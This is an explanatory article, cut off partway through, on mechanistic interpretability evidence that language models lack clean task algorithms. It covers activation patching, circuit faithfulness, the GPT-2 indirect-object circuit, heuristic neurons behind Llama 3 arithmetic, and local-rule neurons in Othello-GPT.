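# Bags of heuristics, shifting circuits and self-repair as evidence against clean task algorithms in language models

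## Circuits, ablation and what a clean algorithm would look like

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the parts that do it and the steps they carry out. Developers don't write those steps in advance. They design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the network's weights, until the network produces good outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the research as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal.

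Researchers hope to find an algorithm, a short series of steps that a person can read, check and use to predict what the network will do on new inputs. They have found such algorithms in small networks trained for one task, such as addition on a clock face. But several lines of work suggest that large language models may have no single tidy algorithm for many tasks. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how researchers divide a model into parts and how they measure what each part does.

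### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. These scores are the logits, and a standard function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers. At each token's position a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a code for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream:

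residual stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLP layers so far

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The logits are a linear function of the final sum, apart from a rescaling, so researchers can split any token's logit into the contributions of separate components.

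Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and it "attends" most to the positions with the largest weights. It takes a transformed copy of the information at the positions it attends to and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues observed that where a head attends and what it copies are separate operations, so researchers can study them one at a time. The heads in a layer also work independently, and their outputs add up.

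An MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of its own. The layer compares its input with the neuron's input vector, or key, and the closeness of the match sets a single number, the neuron's activation. That number then scales the neuron's output vector, or value. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

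a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its output vector. A neuron with activation 3 adds three times its output vector; a neuron with activation 0 adds nothing. If the output vector points towards the tokens "158" and "159", say, then the neuron raises the logits of those tokens whenever its key matches.

The key-and-value description comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They took 160 random neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training snippets that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns, and the students found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The link from pattern to output was much looser. Even in the upper layers,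 the token that scored highest in a neuron's output vector matched the next word of its top snippet at most about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, but in at least 68% of the examples they tested, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it.

That view has lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation.

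### Taking parts out and swapping them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the model and observing how its output changes.

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes a component's contribution. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual level. Many therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. If every prompt in the set is followed by a name, for instance, the average preserves the information that a name comes next but removes the information about which name.

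Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the following recipe:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

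The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can detect. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum finds components that process the landmark, while keeping the landmark and changing the language from English to Italian finds those that process the language. The experiment misses any component that responds the same way to both prompts, however much the model depends on it.

The direction of patching can also affect the result. Patching an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt tests whether a component is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components can produce the behavior alone, replacing the activation of only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time for necessity misses both.

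Researchers must also choose which of a component's effects to count. Suppose component A feeds both the output and component C, which also feeds the output. A's direct effect is what it adds to the output itself. Its total effect also includes everything that C does differently because of A. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, while it answered multiple-choice questions. The two tracked each other "only somewhat". One head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came almost entirely through later heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this difference, but guessed that later parts of the model might reduce logits that are too strong.

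### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything else and measure how much of the performance survives. The measure is faithfulness. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, define it for a circuit c in a model M as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is its value when only the circuit is left intact, NL(M) its value in the untouched model, and NL(∅) its value when every component is mean-ablated.

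In an invented example, the full model answers a prompt correctly, so the correct answer has the highest logit and NL(M) = 1. With everything ablated, the correct answer's logit is 5 and the highest logit is 10, so NL(∅) = 0.5. With only the circuit intact, the correct answer's logit is 9 and the highest is 10, so NL(c) = 0.9. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The subtraction stops a circuit from getting credit for what the model can do without task information. But the score is only a proxy for accuracy and can make a circuit look better than it is. In the invented example, the circuit scores 0.8 but still gets the answer wrong because another token has a higher logit. Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit, which means the circuit recovers 96% of the normalised logit on average, but not necessarily 96% of the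 answers.

A high faithfulness score also does not show that the circuit is complete. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel, a researcher who finds one will measure perfect faithfulness and miss the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

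### Features and superposition

So far the parts have been heads and neurons, because the architecture is built from them. But these may be the wrong parts to use. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look instead for features, which are directions in a model's activations, usually spread over many neurons. Each feature represents one property of the input.

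Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, is the leading explanation of why neurons are so mixed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions, which have room for only two directions at right angles. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap causes errors only when features occur together, so rare features can share space with few errors. As Barez and colleagues stress, superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

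Attention heads have the same problem as neurons, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units for dividing a network. If they are right, a mechanism that looks complicated at the level of neurons could look simpler under a better division.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of a clean circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with only 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time,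 with an average logit difference of 3.56.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that the model does more or less this. They worked backwards from the output, asking at each stage which earlier heads fed the ones they had just found, and arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

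1. **Spotting the repeat.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, which match the current token to an earlier occurrence and attend to whatever came after it, supply the same information by another route, with help from previous token heads.
2. **Ruling out the repeated name.** At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this record from the second "John" and add a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
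3. **Copying what is left.** Name mover heads, also at the end of the sentence, attend to the names. With "John" suppressed they attend mostly to "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which take over when researchers remove the regular ones.

The evidence for individual steps was good. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences that had the same opening clause but in which Mary gave the drink to John. The model's preference flipped from 3.55 in favour of the right name to 3.16 in favour of the wrong one, as expected if those heads carry the decisive information.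 They also used the account to construct inputs that cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeats the correct name ("Mary had a good day") raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while repeating "John" again did not raise it.

The circuit as a whole did less well, keeping 87% of the full model's logit difference when run on its own. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference, so the model had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out. They had also set aside the MLP layers. GPT-2 small cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed, and nobody had explained what those layers contribute.

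Even so, IOI became the field's standard example of a successful circuit analysis. It identifies a few steps, each with a plain meaning and a known location, which together predict what the model does when someone tampers with it. Researchers still use IOI as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### Building blocks and behaviour-specific circuits

Work of this sort can aim at two different things, and IOI contains some of each.

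A building-block mechanism is a component, or a small group of components, that does the same job in many tasks. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers to find such mechanisms that might carry over to larger ones. Their main find was induction heads. In text of the form A B … A, an induction head raises the score of B, whatever A and B are. A researcher who understood a few dozen such parts could recognise them wherever they appeared. For that to work, each part has to keep its job from one task to the next, and the researcher's units have to match the parts the model reuses. IOI gave this idea mixed support. Induction heads appeared in the circuit, but their output there marked a position instead of raising the score of a repeated token.

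A behaviour-specific circuit is a circuit meant to explain how a model carries out one task or behaviour. To find one, a researcher chooses a set of prompts to represent the task and looks for the components that matter on average across them. This method assumes that a fairly small part of the model does most of the computation for the task, and that the same part does so for every prompt in the task. It also assumes that removing a component reveals what it was doing before it was removed.

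Both aims are based on an idea that Sharkey and colleagues call fundamental to deep learning, that networks generalise because they handle many cases with shared computation. Three findings cast doubt on this idea or on the methods that rely on it. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic by adding up small contributions from many neurons, each responding to its own simple pattern in the numbers. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a single task find different circuits when they reword the prompt. And when they ablate a component, later components often change what they do and restore part of the lost output.

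## How Llama 3 does arithmetic with heuristic neurons

Arithmetic is a useful test of whether language models learn algorithms, because most people already know an algorithm for it. In October 2024 Nikankin and colleagues looked for evidence that four models had either learned an algorithm, like the column method children learn at school, or memorised the sums in their training text. They concluded that the models do something in between. They call a single neuron's rule a heuristic, and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". One such rule is to raise the logits of answers between 150 and 180 when the result lies in that range. Each neuron also raises the logits of many wrong answers, but more neurons raise the logit of the right answer than of any other.

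Most of the experiments used Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The main ones were repeated on the larger Llama3-70B and on two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the four had extra training on arithmetic. With operands (the two numbers in the problem) from 0 to 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. The older models are much less accurate. Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

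### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

Every prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to 999, so it produces the whole answer in one step. Division meant whole-number division, so the right answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" was 11. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

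They began with activation patching on whole heads and MLP layers, using activations from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", in the run on "226 − 68 =". They then measured how far the output moved from the first prompt's answer, r, towards the second prompt's answer, r′:

E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

P is the probability of an answer before patching and P\* its probability afterwards. Suppose patching one layer cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first term, for 38, is then 2, the second, for 158, is 1, and the effect is their average, 1.5. Because both terms are relative changes, a tiny absolute rise in the probability of an unlikely answer can produce a large effect. Nikankin and colleagues checked this by using logits instead of probabilities, and the same components had the largest effects.

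Llama3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, but six were enough for a faithfulness of 0.96 or more on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. The MLP layers had much larger effects, and the circuit includes all of them.

Llama 3 uses three of the heads for all four operators. One copies the first number to the last position (the equals sign), another copies the operator there, and the third copies the second number. To test whether these heads carry any other information, Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier attention into the positions the heads copy from, and performance did not change. Each head therefore carries information about only one token, so the model starts combining the two numbers only at the equals sign.

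The attention heads carry some properties of each number along with its token, because the first MLP layer has already added those properties at the number's position. One neuron in that layer tracks whether a number is greater than 100, and another tracks whether it ends in 8.

To find which layers produce the answer, Nikankin and colleagues next trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the model's internal vector at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The circuit has almost no attention heads that late, so the MLP layers from 16 up must produce the answer.

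Each of those layers has about 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time and found that a few had large effects and most had almost none. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5%, and mean-ablated the rest. Across 16 layers, that leaves 3,200 neurons per operator.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later disrupted addition with even fewer neurons in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*. When they zeroed the 320 neurons most important for addition across all of Llama3-8B, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they zeroed 320 random neurons instead, accuracy was 92.1%.

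Most neurons that are important for one of the four operators also seem to be important for any given other one, which matters for anyone hoping to find reusable parts. Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, and they treat the operators as having four separate circuits. But that number seems to come from an overlap measure that understates sharing. For each pair of operators, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set, and got 54% on average. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240, or 70% of each set. The overlap doesn't show whether a shared neuron does the same thing for both operators.

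### Working through 226 − 68

The answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158. Four of the neurons whose patterns match this prompt are:

| Neuron | Pattern | Why the prompt matches |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, neuron 360 | second number ends in 8 | 68 ends in 8 |
| Layer 17, neuron 4942 | second number is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50 | 68 is 18 above 50 |
| Layer 24, neuron 12439 | result is between 150 and 180 | 158 is in the range |
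| Layer 30, neuron 1582 | result ends in 8 | 158 ends in 8 |

Many other subtraction neurons don't match a problem whose result is 158. Neuron 8806 in layer 30 responds when the two numbers are identical, and it promotes "0". Neuron 1647 in layer 29 responds when the result is a multiple of 8, and 158 is not.

Nikankin and colleagues call the last two neurons in the table direct heuristics. Their activation depends on both numbers, and their output vectors raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. The first two are indirect heuristics, which depend on only one number. Knowing that the second number ends in 8 doesn't help determine the answer until the model combines it with the first number. Accordingly, the highest-scoring number tokens in neuron 360's output vector are 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection to its pattern. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons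 supply information to later layers, but they did not trace which later neurons use it. "Bag" therefore describes the direct heuristics better, because their contributions to the logits add up in any order, while an indirect heuristic has to come before whatever depends on it.

The paper does not give the number of logits that each neuron adds on this prompt. An invented example shows how the addition can work. Suppose four direct rules are active, the two real ones from the table and two made-up ones of the same general kind:

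| Rule | 158 | 157 | 168 | 148 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Tens digit is 5 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

Each of the four rules promotes several wrong answers along with the right one, but the wrong answers differ, and only 158 satisfies all the rules.

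The example also shows that the remaining rules can make up for the loss of some rules but not others. Without the first rule, 158 still leads by 4 to 3. Without the third, 158 ties with 157 and every other number in the 150s, and the model could easily get the answer wrong.

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must receive an input that already depends, at least roughly, on the difference between the two numbers. The heuristic account describes when the neuron is active but doesn't explain how the model computes that difference. A rival account, in which models add numbers by representing them as positions on circles and rotating them, would explain part of this.

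### Matching neurons to rules

A few well-chosen neurons could be curiosities, so Nikankin and colleagues needed a systematic way to label thousands. They looked through activation patterns by eye and settled on five types of heuristic:

- **Range:** a number or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Modulo:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
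- **Digit pattern:** a number or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** the two numbers are the same.
- **Multi-result:** the neuron promotes a small set of unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. They used this type only for division.

A program then compared every important neuron with every specific rule. Take the rule "result between 150 and 180" for addition, and neuron 2850 in layer 29:

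1. Record the neuron's activation on every addition prompt.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to that prompt's correct answer. The product measures how much the neuron helps on that prompt.
3. List the prompts that satisfy the rule. With operands from 0 to 300 there are about 5,100.
4. List the same number of prompts on which the neuron scores highest.
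5. Compute the share of prompts that appear on both lists. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

The program skips the second step for an indirect heuristic because the output vector isn't expected to favour the answer. A neuron can get several labels. The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the threshold is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. Only about 6% of addition prompts have a result between 150 and 180, so a randomly activating neuron would score about 0.06 on that rule, and a score of 0.6 is strong evidence of a real pattern. But half of all prompts have an even first number, so a random neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by manually estimating false matches and do not report how many unimportant neurons would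 also get a label.

The result also depends on which rules are considered. When Du and colleagues applied the same procedure to their 320 addition neurons, they considered only rules about single digits of the sum, such as "ends in 6", and 66 neurons (about 20%) got a label. They took this as a sign that a neuron's highest activations don't fully show what it does. The narrower set of rules must explain part of the difference, since it left out ranges, remainders other than the last digit, and rules about the operands.

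### Knocking out the rules

Labels describe when a neuron is active. Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the model relies on the neurons as their labels imply.

In the first, they took one heuristic at a time and set all the neurons with that label to zero. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that satisfied the rule and 100 that did not, all of which it had answered correctly before. If the labels are right, the first group should suffer more. On average, it did:

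| Operator | Accuracy on prompts that satisfy the rule | Accuracy on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The gap is 30 points for addition but only 9 for multiplication. Accuracy on the other prompts also fell, so the neurons have some effects that their labels don't describe. This would make sense if many of them have several roles, as their multiple labels suggest.

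Nikankin and colleagues report that accuracy on matching prompts falls by an average of 29 points from 95%, though the averages in the table imply a slightly smaller drop. So the model still answers most of these prompts correctly without the heuristic expected to help. They offer two explanations. First, some neurons don't respond to many of the prompts they should, so removing them has little effect on those prompts. Second, each prompt also draws on other types of heuristic, which still push up the right answer, as in the invented example when the first range rule is missing.

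The second experiment tested the combination of heuristics. For each prompt, Nikankin and colleagues used the two numbers and the correct result to work out which heuristics should apply. They then ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons whose heuristics did not apply. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated the matching neurons, in both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The effect was weaker in the two older models.

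This is the best evidence in the paper for the bag of heuristics, because the labels predict which neurons are needed to answer a particular prompt. However, the targeted neurons were chosen for their high matching scores and the control neurons were chosen at random, so some of the gap could come from that difference.

Ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing what it contributes, because a calculation can fail in many ways. Du and colleagues therefore tried to produce specific wrong answers. To turn a result ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they set the 50 neurons most important for "ends in 6" to zero. They then set the 50 most important for "ends in 7" to their average activation on prompts whose results end in 7. "120 + 16 =" should then give 137 instead of 136. Averaged over all pairs of digits, this worked in 81% of cases for the ones digit and 68% for the tens digit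 in Llama3-8B. In other sizes of the same family, it changed the ones digit as intended less often, in 49% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 42% for Llama3-70B.

Du and colleagues chose the neurons by training a linear classifier to predict each digit from the activations of all 320 neurons, then ranking the neurons by their weights. Their success supports the claim that small groups of neurons control particular features of the answer, but it doesn't validate the 0.6 matching procedure, because they had abandoned it.

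When Du and colleagues tried to change a final 0 into another digit, they succeeded 95% of the time for 2 and 93% for 9, but only 30% for 4. If the neurons for each digit were independent rules, 9 should be no closer to 0 than 4 is. On a circle of ten digits, however, 9 is next to 0 and 4 is nearly opposite. They suspected a link to the circular representations in the rival account, but left the question for later work.

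### Why the model gets some answers wrong

An algorithm such as column addition works for any numbers if each step is done correctly, but a collection of heuristics may not cover every case. Llama3-8B does make mistakes, even with operands below 300. Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible reasons. Too few heuristics may apply to the failed prompts, or enough may apply but contribute too little to the correct answer, either because the neurons don't activate when they should or because their output vectors give that answer a low logit.

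On average, more heuristic neurons matched the 50 prompts that the model got wrong than the 50 it got right. This counts against the explanation that the model fails because too few heuristic neurons match the prompt. The total push towards the correct answer was slightly stronger on the successful prompts, which favours the explanation that the model fails because this push is too weak.

The difference was slight and the sample was small. The comparison also measures only contributions to the correct token's logit, not to the logits of competing tokens. In the invented example, the model would also fail to output 158 if some neuron added 3 to the logit of 157. The analysis gives a plausible general reason for errors, but it can't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

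Du and colleagues showed that stronger steering can correct errors. They used their method to steer Llama3-8B towards the right digit in 388 problems where it had got the ones digit wrong, and succeeded in 213. They had to know the right digit in advance, so this tests the mechanism but isn't a way to improve the model.

### How the heuristics develop in training

A finished model might contain traces of an earlier method, for instance if it first learned an algorithm and then replaced it with quicker rules, or the reverse. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such traces in Pythia-6.9B, using published copies of the model from throughout its training. They compared the final model, at step 143,000, with copies saved every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which arithmetic worked reasonably well.

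The final heuristics accumulated gradually during training. At each successive checkpoint, more neurons had the heuristic labels they would have at the end. Other neurons had heuristic labels for a while and then lost them, but these contributed less to performance. On average, the neurons that kept their labels to the end supplied 79% of the total contribution from all heuristic neurons at a checkpoint.

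Nikankin and colleagues then repeated the prompt-by-prompt ablation at every checkpoint. At every stage, removing 25 matching heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, a far larger drop than removing 25 random heuristic neurons caused. They conclude on their project page that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely to have existed at any of these stages.

The experiment rules out a second mechanism strong enough to give right answers without the heuristic neurons. It can't rule out an algorithm that runs through those same neurons, because ablating them would break the algorithm too. Pythia-6.9B also never became good at arithmetic, so its training provides little evidence about whether good models pass through an algorithmic stage. At the end of training, it gets only 4% of subtractions right, and it reaches 75% on division largely because half of the division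 prompts have the answer 0. The study had no public checkpoints of Llama3-8B to examine instead.

### Between an algorithm and a table of answers

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. Each rule is general enough to cover many sums, including sums the model may never have seen. But it covers only its own pattern, and nothing guarantees that the rules together always give the right answer. A year later, in the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025), the study's senior author, Belinkov, still placed the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation.

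The researchers also concluded that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture instead of adjustments to a finished model. They speculated that models learn simple rules early and then keep reinforcing them. Both ideas go further than the experiments. All the prompts asked for an answer in a single step, so the results don't show what a model can do when it writes out its working, which is where an algorithm like column addition would be easiest to follow.

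Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. The first is that people chose the types of heuristic. Researchers tend to find the patterns they can recognise, so the 9% of important neurons without a label may follow rules that nobody has thought of. Some of the labelled neurons may also have neater descriptions than their labels.

They also looked for the circuit only on sums that the model already got right, so they would have missed any component that matters mainly when the model fails. The prompts all had the same format, but Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) have since found many of the same neurons at work in word problems and computer code.

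The second acknowledged limit is that Llama 3 receives a number such as 226 as a single token, with no visible digits. A model that receives 2, 2 and 6 separately might be more likely to learn to add digit by digit, as people do in column addition. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested both kinds of model and found a digit-by-digit structure in each.

Researchers searched for neurons whose activations distinguish the single-digit sums within a larger addition, such as 7 + 1 in the ones place of 347 + 231. They replaced the activations of the neurons for the ones digit with those from 261 + 512. The correct answers are 578 and 773, but after the swap the model answered 573, which has the ones digit of the second answer and the other digits of the first. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended hybrid in 51% of additions for the ones digit, 33%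 for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that reads numbers one digit at a time, showed a similar separation of neurons by digit position.

Baeumel and colleagues argue from this that the models' arithmetic has more structure than a collection of heuristics. The two findings are partly compatible. A neuron for "result ends in 8" could belong to a group that handles the ones digit. A neuron for "result between 150 and 180" fits less easily into a group for a single digit, because its range covers several tens digits.

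Their digit groups are also far from sparse. In Llama3-8B, a group for addition included 60% of a layer's MLP neurons on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main experiments left out sums that involve carrying, and without carrying, column addition is just three separate small sums. The overlap between operators was also much lower. Of the top 100 neurons per layer, addition and subtraction shared about 19% for the ones digit and 9% for the tens. The two studies ranked neurons differently, one by their effect on the answer and the other by how well they distinguish digits, so neither overlap figure can be used to correct the other.

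*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that a combination of heuristics predicts models' comparisons of quantities better than the alternatives it considers, and adds that heuristic and exact computation can coexist in the same model. The arithmetic experiments don't rule this out for Llama 3. They show that it depends on neurons that behave like rules, but those neurons could still be steps in a more orderly calculation.

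## Local rules in a board-game model, and whether many rules make an algorithm

A board game is a cleaner test than arithmetic because researchers know the exact rules and can also check the intermediate steps. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without pictures of the board or the rules of the game.

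In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colour of discs all over the board, and those colours depend on every earlier move. Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time.

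The model does this with an internal record of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "yours". By the middle layers, the probes were right about 99% of the time. The model also uses this record to make its predictions. Nanda and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in this record by adding a vector to the residual stream. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position when scored against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

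This leaves open how the model computes the board from the moves and how it computes the legal moves from the board. In July 2024 four researchers posted an interim report on both questions. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single short algorithm.

### One rule and its neuron

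*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that accompanied the report, traces a rule through neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at 0). The rule concerns A4, a square on the edge of the board, and the squares B4, C4 and D4, which run from it towards the centre:

*If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

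"Theirs" means the player who has just moved. The rule makes sense because a disc on A4 often traps discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, and all three squares then belong to that player. The model carries it out as follows:

1. When A4 appears in the list of moves, its token vector and a layer-0 neuron that detects A4 both push neuron 421 to fire.
2. Another layer-0 neuron, number 377, holds neuron 421 back if B4 is still blank.
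3. If B4 came earlier in the game, three attention heads carry a strong signal from that position and switch neuron 377 off.
4. Neuron 421 then fires, and its output vector moves the three squares towards "theirs".

A similar check must exist for C4, but the case study did not trace it.

In a sample of 50 games, neuron 421 fired on A4 in 44. The other six were the only games in which B4 or C4 was blank. But in seven of the 44, the neuron was wrong about at least one square, because the disc on A4 had trapped discs in some other direction and B4 or C4 still belonged to the other player. Neuron 421 responds to whether those squares are occupied, not to whose discs they hold. In all seven games, the probes showed the right owner by layer 4, so other parts of the model had made up for the error.

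The rule is also only a small part of the computation. In the game where the researchers found it, it explained 20–25% of the shift in C4 between layers 0 and 1, and two other neurons that push squares in the same column explained some more. The rule applies to only one place on the board, so the same pattern one column over needs another neuron.

### From the board to legal moves

The rules for choosing moves are tidier. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs starts next to the empty square and ends at one of the player's own. The 2024 report counts 1,036 such patterns and identifies 610 neurons that detect the patterns for a single square almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines how often a neuron fires when it should with how often it is right when it fires; 1 is perfect.) Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of the patterns.

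When the researchers ablated a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6, the probability of its move fell by only 1.5% on average, and the probabilities of other squares barely changed. Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the move by 15%, so those neurons suppress it. The researchers suspected that the suppression evens out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

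In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree used up to four yes-or-no questions about the board to predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern that makes a particular square a legal move, such as a diagonal. As a control, they zeroed the same neurons in positions where a different pattern made that square legal.

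For squares other than those nearest the centre, the move lost at least nine-tenths of its probability in 34% of the matching positions and 8% of the control positions. So the trees identify neurons that matter for particular patterns, but in about two-thirds of the matching positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues inferred that they were missing other mechanisms.

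### A test that the rules failed

Maar's student project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), gave a less favourable result. Maar looked for neurons that compute which discs a move flips. One promising example, neuron 1411 in layer 1, seemed to respond when a new disc trapped a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar defined a family of such rules by end square, direction and number of discs flipped, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

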